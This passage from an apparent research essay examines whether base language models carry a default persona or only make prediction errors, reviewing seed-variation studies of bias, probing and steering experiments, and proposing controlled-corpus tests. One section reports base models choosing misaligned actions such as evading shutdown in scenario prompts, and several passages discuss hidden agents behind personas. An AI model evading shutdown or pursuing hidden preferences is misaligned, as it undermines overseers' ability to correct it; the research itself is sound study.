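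Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the differences remained substantial when only the initial weights varied. Averaging may explain part of the contrast, because differences between seeds on separate tests tend to cancel in an overall score. A study of one particular lean doesn't benefit from this averaging.

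### Seeds and measures of bias

Measures of social bias have varied more between seeds than measures of accuracy have. The early evidence comes from BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in hidden words rather than to continue text. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, each with a different seed. They then trained five small classifiers on top of each pretrained model to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. This design separates variation between pretraining seeds from variation between classifiers trained on the same pretrained model.

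Accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. Bias, measured as the correlation between a model's gender preferences for the occupations and the actual share of women and men in them, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from the classifiers, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. The direction of the bias was systematic, since the models tended to follow the stereotypes, but its strength was partly random, so a study of a single copy of BERT could have found almost no bias or a great deal.

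*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" at the start of sentences such as "He is a nurse" for each of 923 professions. Across five BERT seeds, the scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.6. The scores also kept changing within a single run after the loss had stopped improving. These fluctuations were no larger for rare professions than for common ones, perhaps because the word to predict was always a common pronoun rather than a rare word.

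Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, which they attribute to small and poorly designed tests rather than to real differences between the models. If they are right, much of the apparent variation between seeds is measurement noise. Repeating the same test would not reveal this, because it would reuse the same few flawed items. Researchers would have to test each seed with several independent sets of questions.

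A more regular result in the same models was an abrupt shift towards male words early in training, while they were learning grammatical gender. Male words are probably more common in the corpus, and models learn word frequencies before they learn to use context, so such a shift could recur in every run without being a trait.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

We can also see what persists by training a model further. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number just mentioned. They tested for this by asking a model to choose an allocation, either directly or after first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of answers, rescaled to run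 from −1 to 1.

They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on both the instruction data usually used with that model and the data usually used with the other, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. Models with the same instruction data should have similar scores if the biases came from that data, while models with the same pretraining should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

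Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits the models' scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. It was 0.10 for groups based on pretraining, 0.03 for groups based on instruction data and 0.01 for random groups. The order is clear, but even the pretraining groups were loose. A comparison of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B versions fine-tuned by people outside the study gave the same order. This second comparison is a useful check because the main experiment trained only a small set of added weights, which might have limited the influence of the instruction data.

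"Pretraining" here covers everything that differed between the two original models. T5 has a different architecture from OLMo, and it was trained on a different corpus to fill in missing passages instead of continuing text. Each model was also pretrained only once, so some of the contrast could come from the pretraining seed. In BERT, changing that seed alone moved a bias measure from 0.1 to 0.7.

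The base models showed very little bias on the three tests for which the team reports their scores. OLMo scored between 0 and 0.04, and T5 between −0.03 and 0.09. After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 for one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. They may be right, but a bias that is absent from a base model's output can't explain the distortions in that output. The experiment is better evidence about where an assistant's habits come from than about a base model's character.

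### What else has to vary

If a lean recurs across seeds, random error is not the cause. But models trained from different seeds still share a corpus, an architecture and a training objective, and each of these can produce a lean without any persona, as shown above. To narrow down the cause, researchers have to vary these too.

Training on new documents from the same sources would expose quirks of the original sample, while training on documents with different content would show whether the lean follows the text. Sellam and colleagues ran the second kind of test for gender by randomly swapping pronouns in the training text. After further pretraining on the altered text, the average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. It was 0.19 in 25 models trained on that text from the start, although the difference from 0.26 could be chance. The remaining correlation may have come from the classifiers,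 which learned from a separate set of texts. An equivalent experiment on political opinions would be harder, because no simple swap turns a left-wing article into a right-wing one.

Using two existing corpora is easier but less informative. The corpora that Ceron's team compared had very similar political stances, so a lean that appears in models trained on each of them has hardly been tested against a change of data.

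Comparing architectures can rule out causes peculiar to one kind of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers, the usual architecture, with two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All three went through the same phases of learning. Three factors explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behaviour on individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Very different networks can therefore develop the same habits because they learn from the same statistics. The remaining variation could still include a lean towards certain opinions, since such a lean may depend on only a few words in a long text.

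Developers differ in many ways at once, including how they filter and mix their data and whether they add instructions or safety material before calling a model finished. A lean found in only one company's models probably comes from that company's choices. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are similar in size and design, yet their fine-tuned versions still formed separate groups in the cross-tuning study. If a lean appears in every company's models, such choices are a less likely cause. But the companies' models are not independent tests, because the companies train similar networks on much the same web text, which increasingly includes the output of one another's assistants. Even if all their base models had the same default persona, this shared text would be the most likely reason.

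## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Defenders of either explanation can excuse evidence that doesn't fit, usually by saying that the model has limited abilities. In the persona account, the excuse is that the model played a character badly. Marks and colleagues make this argument about Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic assistant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning and then answered "No". The researchers trace the answer to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray an Assistant who knows the answer but says "No" to such questions, perhaps suspecting a trick, and that it couldn't reconcile the two. Someone who sees the model as an imperfect predictor would attribute the same "No" to a habit of wording.

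Both explanations are plausible, because models do have limits, and the answer favours neither. Philosophers of science call a choice between theories underdetermined when the available evidence fits all of them. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Researchers need tests for which the theories predict different results, and they need to make those predictions before seeing the results.

### What each side must say in advance

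Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, not known the right number, or chosen 50 for another purpose, such as a coded message. Only the last possibility would count against the persona selection model. Having the same author write a chemistry textbook would separate the first two. If the textbook also gives 50°C, the author lacks the knowledge, and if it gives 100°C, the mistake belongs to the character. The same check works on a language model, so the claim that an error comes from limited capability can be shown to be false.

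A defender of the pure-predictor account who blames limited capacity should therefore name the missing ability and measure it separately. If a model can't tell Republicans from Democrats, for example, it should also do badly at guessing a writer's party. The defender should also say which kinds of training text the prompt resembles and use that to predict the direction of the error. A defender of the persona account should list the traits, the rough size of their effect and the voices they will appear in, and should blame lack of skill only where the model fails in every voice. A defender of the agent account has to measure the preferences separately, as explained earlier.

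The other two explanations are easier to test. To show target mismatch, an experimenter has to measure the corpus and find that it agrees with the model. A format artefact is an apparent distortion caused by the layout or wording of a question, so it should change when the experimenter changes the feature that causes it.

The table gives the answers that each cause would produce if it acted alone.

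| Test | Target mismatch | Format artefact | Approximation error | Default persona | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a simple correction learned on held-out training text remove the distortion? | No, the model already fits that text | No, ordinary text lacks the feature that causes it | No, training has already made the easy corrections | Yes, if the persona affects ordinary text | Only if the correction depends on outcomes |
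| Where do the answers move, relative to the corpus? | Nowhere | To a letter, position or word | To the pooled average, an even split or a more common context | To one person's opinions | To whatever brings about preferred outcomes |
| Do leanings on unrelated topics go together beyond their correlation in the corpus? | No | Not once the wording varies | Rarely | Yes | Only where the outcomes are related |
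| Do the leanings enter other speakers' voices? | Only as they do in the corpus | Yes, in the same layout | Mainly between voices that are easy to confuse | Yes | Yes, if that affects the outcome |
| Do probabilities change with the desirability of an outcome? | Only as they do in the corpus | No | No | Possibly, following the persona's tastes | Yes |
| Does suppressing an internal persona representation remove several distortions at once? | No | No | No, and prediction gets worse | Yes, and prediction improves | Only if the agent works through that representation |

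### The correction test

The first test builds on local loss optimality, the condition Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain calibration. A researcher takes passages kept out of training in which a speaker takes a side on some proposal, and records the probability the model gave to each side. The researcher then looks for a simple adjustment that lowers the loss, such as adding the same constant to the log-odds of every left-wing answer.

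Suppose speakers take the left-wing side in half of 400 such passages, while the model predicts 57% on average. The observed rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the seven-point lean is nearly three standard errors from zero. A constant of about −0.3 removes the lean. The last step is to apply the same constant to the model's survey answers and see whether their lean disappears too.

If it does, that somewhat weakens the pure-predictor account, because training has missed an improvement that adjusting a single number could make. A default persona that affects ordinary text would produce this kind of missed improvement. If no simple correction helps and the survey lean remains, the cause is probably the questionnaire, the choice of target or an error too complicated for a simple correction. The test would also miss a persona that appears only in response to unfamiliar prompts, and defenders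 of that explanation would have to specify those prompts beforehand.

The passages have to be new to the model. LeBrun and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium gave its training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities by about its fifth pass over them, but still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences from the same language. A correction fitted to the training sentences would therefore have changed almost nothing. Small leans are a problem even with new text, because a seven-point lean adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss on each answer, and training may not have removed such a small error. The researcher also has to show that the selected passages resemble the survey prompts, or the correction may not transfer.

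The calibration experiments come closest to running this test on base models, but they used questions with correct answers. Testing opinions would require an open corpus and a good way to find passages in which speakers take sides, and no one seems to have published an attempt.

### Pulls, profiles and voices

The point towards which the answers move can reveal the cause, but the amount by which group differences shrink can't, as the derivation of a common pull showed. A persona with middling views would still look like pooling, so the test needs topics on which the pooled average, an even split and the suspected persona's opinion are far apart.

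The comparison also needs the right part of the corpus. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style, from bullet points to the phrase "delve into", in text from base models and in samples of training corpora. The features were on average eight times as frequent in text from the base version of OLMo 1B as in its corpus. Mahapatra attributes much of this difference to the prompts, which drew out explanatory prose, while the corpus contained every kind of document. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would also have favoured common patterns. "Delve into" was 178 times as frequent in text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B as in the reference text, but Llama's corpus isn't public, so the reference text came from another model's corpus. If Llama's developers trained it on chatbot prose, its frequent use of the phrase may accurately reflect its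 training data.

The third test is whether a model's errors on different topics fit one profile. Errors to the left on both taxation and welfare could come from an ordinary mistake about who is speaking, since a model that overestimates the number of left-wing speakers will err to the left on every topic on which those speakers agree. Topics are more informative if a speaker's view on one does not predict their view on the other in the corpus. Approximation error alone gives no reason to expect linked errors on two such topics, but a persona would link them because the same character holds both opinions.

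Errors in measuring the corpus can mimic this result. Suppose a labelling method finds 60% of the left-leaning documents and 75% of the right-leaning ones on every issue. A corpus with equal numbers of each would then appear to have a stance of (60 − 75)/(60 + 75), or −0.11. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would seem to lean left of it on every issue, as if the model had a political character. Researchers would have to correct for the labelling rates before subtracting the corpus's stance from the model's. Ceron and colleagues have the data closest to what is required, but they compared the pattern of stances and did not look for a shared profile in the differences between model and corpus.

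*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across documents from a single speaker. A default persona would have characteristics that persist across documents from different speakers, which is the basis for the test of voices. A nurse and a pirate in the same novel may share the novelist's attitudes, which a good predictor would reproduce even without a default persona. It is therefore safer to take the voices from separate kinds of document, such as a nursing forum and a ship's log.

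Researchers have studied this sort of leakage mostly in post-trained models. When prompted to simulate users, for example, these models tend to produce people who are more patient and cooperative than real users. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), such leakage is informative because standard post-training computes the loss only on the assistant's words, so it does not directly train the model to change how it predicts the user's. If the Assistant were one character among many, its tastes should stay within its own turns. No post-training has singled out a character in a true base model, so a defender of the persona account has to explain what would give one character extra weight.

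### Outcomes and internal representations

The coin-flip experiment is the only test in the table that researchers have run on a base model in nearly the right form, and they found no dependence on outcomes. Its weakness was that the preferences came from the post-trained version. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, show how one might measure a model's preferences internally. They had two post-trained models choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's activations, to predict the scores. In Gemma 3 27B, its predictions for new tasks correlated with the real scores at about 0.87. When the team added the probe's direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task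 between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The same probe can be used to test for an agent behind the characters. If one agent played every persona, some of its preferences should remain whichever persona was active. Gilg's team had the models adopt several personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. A probe trained only on the Assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The internal representation apparently tracks the current character's preferences, as expected if the model simulates characters and reuses the same machinery for each. The team found no clear sign of preferences that stayed fixed across personas, which counts somewhat against a hidden agent in these models. However, the number of personas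 was small, and an agent's preferences might be encoded in a different direction from the probe's.

To run this on a base model, one could write stories in which different characters choose between two tasks, and train the probe on their choices. One would then tie each task to a different outcome of an event that no character controls, such as a coin toss or the weather. A pure predictor should represent what each character wants without letting it affect the predicted outcome. The prompts should read like records of real events, so that storytelling conventions don't determine the outcome.

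Suppressing the representation of a persona tests whether several distortions share a cause. If one persona produces the opinion lean, the narrow range of voices and the misplaced confidence, weakening it should reduce all three. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to this in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a post-trained model, reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant, and took the average difference in activations as the direction for "user". Adding this direction changed two distortions together. Requests became shorter and more casual, and their score for resembling real users' messages rose from 1.5 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of conversations in which the simulated user gave up early enough to be counted rose from 48% to 67%.

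But the improvement was partly an overshoot. The simulated user rarely left at the same point as the real one, with the exact-match rate rising from 4.4% to 5.9% at medium strength and falling back to 4.4% at the highest. In longer tutoring conversations, the steered model also exaggerated the behaviour described in its instructions by about 18 percentage points relative to real users. Someone who checked only whether users gave up more often would have counted this as a success. Prompts can mislead in the same way. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that giving instruction-tuned models a personality changed the tone of what they wrote about social groups without consistently narrowing the gaps between groups.

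A stricter version of the test would also measure the loss on held-out text. Under the persona account, the representation influences the output too strongly, so reducing it by the right amount should make the model a better predictor. If the model only uses the representation to tell speakers apart, any reduction should make prediction worse. The test should cover several strengths of reduction. It should also include random directions as a control, because simply making the output more random could restore variety and lower confidence without involving a persona. Lu and colleagues describe a suitable tool, which changes activations only when they pass a limit along the Assistant Axis. They used it to keep post-trained models near the Assistant, but note that the limit can also be set in the opposite direction. Their experiments on base models measured only how speakers described themselves,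 so the effect on opinions, variety and calibration is unknown.

### A Bayesian example

These tests differ greatly in how much they can tell us. Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit:

$$\frac{P(\text{persona} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{error})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{persona})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{error})}.$$

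The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the result is if the distortion comes from a persona than if it comes from approximation error. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning. Suppose researchers have already ruled out target mismatch and format artefacts, and start with a 20% probability for a persona and 80% for approximation error.

They then find that the lean persists in larger models. Say this has a probability of 80% under the persona account and 60% under approximation error. The 60% is high because some approximation errors shrink very slowly with scale. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so the probability of a persona rises from 20% to 25%.

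Persistence during training is no better as evidence. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small networks trained on ordinary text mixed with examples of a comparison task. When the examples made up 0.01% of the text or less, the networks began answering by position and continued to do so for the rest of training. When the examples made up 1%, this pattern never appeared, so it had looked permanent only because the examples were so rare.

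Next, the researchers subtract the corpus's position and find that the model's remaining errors on unrelated topics all fit one profile. Say the probability of this result is 60% if the model has a persona and 5% if the errors come from approximation. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises the probability of a persona from 25% to 80%. If they had found no shared profile, the probability would have fallen from 25% to about 12%.

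The 5% is the weak point in this estimate. If flawed labels could produce a shared profile as easily as in the calculation above, a fairer figure might be 20%, which would make the ratio 3 and the final probability 50%. The test's value therefore depends largely on how well researchers have measured the corpus. They also cannot multiply by the ratio for persistence once for every model size, because models that share a corpus and a design are likely to share errors too.

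### A controlled-corpus experiment

The surest way to know what is in the corpus is to write the relevant part of it. Two recent projects have each done part of what is needed.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in its coverage of AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most material about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The team then gave the base models prompts that described a situation, cast the model as an AI assistant and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as evading shutdown.

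| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The experiment shows that text can change how a base model portrays an AI assistant. It isn't evidence of a default persona, because the prompt asked for that character. The more interesting result is that documents about good behaviour moved the model by 2.1 in log-odds and those about bad behaviour by only 0.24, though there were about 2,800 of each for every matching question. The pure-predictor account could explain this difference if the web already contained so much about dangerous AI that more of it added little. Under the persona account, the model may have had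 a decent default character that resisted the bad examples. The data fit both explanations, since there was only one training run per corpus and no exact count of what the ordinary text said.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* provides the exact counts that this experiment lacks, because its networks learned from equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Later experiments, with networks of up to 3 billion parameters, showed that equal numbers don't guarantee an equal split. The right answer received 53% to 57% when the wrong answers were unpredictable, but 43% to 45% when they followed a rule that the network could learn. A corpus of opinions could produce a similar effect. If one side always used the same three arguments and the other used hundreds, a network might give the first side too much weight even though both appeared equally often.

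In a decisive experiment, researchers could invent 40 local disputes, some resembling real political ones, and write documents in which two kinds of speaker, say farmers and teachers, take sides. In each dispute, exactly 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour the proposal, so overall support is always 50%. The researchers choose at random which group mostly favours each proposal, and opinions on different proposals are otherwise unrelated. The arguments for and against are equally long and varied. The researchers mix these documents into ordinary text, then make a second corpus with every opinion reversed.

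Let $\ell_1$ be a model's log-odds that a farmer supports a certain proposal after training on the first corpus, and $\ell_2$ the same quantity after training on the second. Then

$$k = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}.$$

The strength $k$ is the part of the answer that follows the text, and the lean $b$ is the part that stays the same when the text reverses. For a proposal that 80% of farmers support in the first corpus, the explanations predict results like these:

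| Explanation | Support after training on each corpus | $k$ | $b$ | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target mismatch | 80% and 20% | 1.39 | 0 | The model looks skewed only beside an outside survey |
| Format artefact | 85% and 27% | 1.36 | 0.37 | $b$ changes sign when the question asks about the opposite proposal |
| Approximation error | 65% and 35% | 0.62 | 0 | $k$ grows with model size and with the number of documents |
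| Default persona | 85% and 27% | 1.36 | 0.37 | $b$ fits one profile across proposals and is similar for farmers and teachers |
| Agent | 80% and 20% | 1.39 | 0 | The figures shift when something the agent prefers depends on the answer |

Random error would push $b$ above or below zero in single models, so the experiment needs several seeds. If $b$ averages zero over the seeds but each model's leans form a coherent profile, every training run has produced its own character. If the leans are scattered over the proposals, they are noise. The experiment also needs several model sizes, to check that $k$ approaches 1.39 and that $b$ behaves as its defenders predicted.

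The greatest risk is the ordinary text that the two corpora share. If it leans left, that lean will remain after the reversal and look like a persona. Tice's team used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. A similar filter could remove most discussion of the chosen subjects. Training a few models on different ordinary text would show whether $b$ changes with it.

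A third corpus could test where personas come from. In 1% of the documents that take sides, a chatbot would argue for the same political side in every dispute. A pure predictor would learn the chatbot's opinions without changing its predictions of what farmers and teachers say. Where nothing indicates who is speaking, support for the chatbot's side should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. A rise to 60%, or any steady shift among clearly identified farmers, would mean that the model gave the chatbot far more weight than its share of the text.

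Each of Tice's runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI. This test would need 45 models, one for each combination of three corpora, five seeds and three sizes (100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters). If compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and the tokens grow with the parameters, training all 45 would take about 17,000 hours, less than one of Tice's runs. These models are small by current standards. A lean of zero would show that prediction training doesn't produce a persona by itself at these sizes, but a much larger model trained on text full of chatbots could still have one.

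### When a persona is also a prediction

One objection applies to all of these tests. If a persona comes from the corpus, a predictor should show it, and the two accounts no longer compete. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* explains, a speaker's traits are consistent, so a model that infers them can predict the speaker's text better.

The objection holds for characters that appear as often as the text implies, but the dispute is about whether the model gives some characters extra weight. That extra weight is the difference between the probability the model gives a character and the probability the text implies, and the third corpus can be used to measure it. A model that gave the chatbot's opinions when writing as a farmer would have learned those opinions from its corpus, but it would still be predicting badly.

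Without such a comparison, the words "persona" and "agent" can fit any model. Take the earlier formula for an agent, in which preferences $U$ tilt an honest prediction $p$. For any output distribution $q$ that gives no probability to continuations $p$ rules out, one can set

$$U(x,c) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)},$$

and the formula reproduces $q$ exactly. Every prediction error then becomes a preference. The description says something new only if the same $U$ also works in situations that nobody used to construct it.

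If both sides expect the same probabilities for every prompt, the same changes after training on a different corpus, and the same effects from altering the network's internal representations, they differ only in how they describe the model. Part of the present debate is close to this point. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues sees very little difference between the essay's probability distribution over characters and the circuitry for simulating authors described in *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development. The commenter also identifies a disagreement that an experiment could settle. *AI 2027* predicts that a great deal of reinforcement learning will distort the existing persona, while the commenter reads the essay as predicting a switch to a new one.

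Prompts unlike anything in the corpus are harder to interpret because the training text barely determines what should follow them, so there may be no correct weight from which a persona could depart. Researchers can still check whether the model's answers to many such prompts fit a single profile. If they do, "default persona" is a useful name for the pattern because the profile helps predict the next answer. The name would still be useful if the cause were a network too small to represent more than a few kinds of speaker, in which case the distortion would be both an approximation error and a character.
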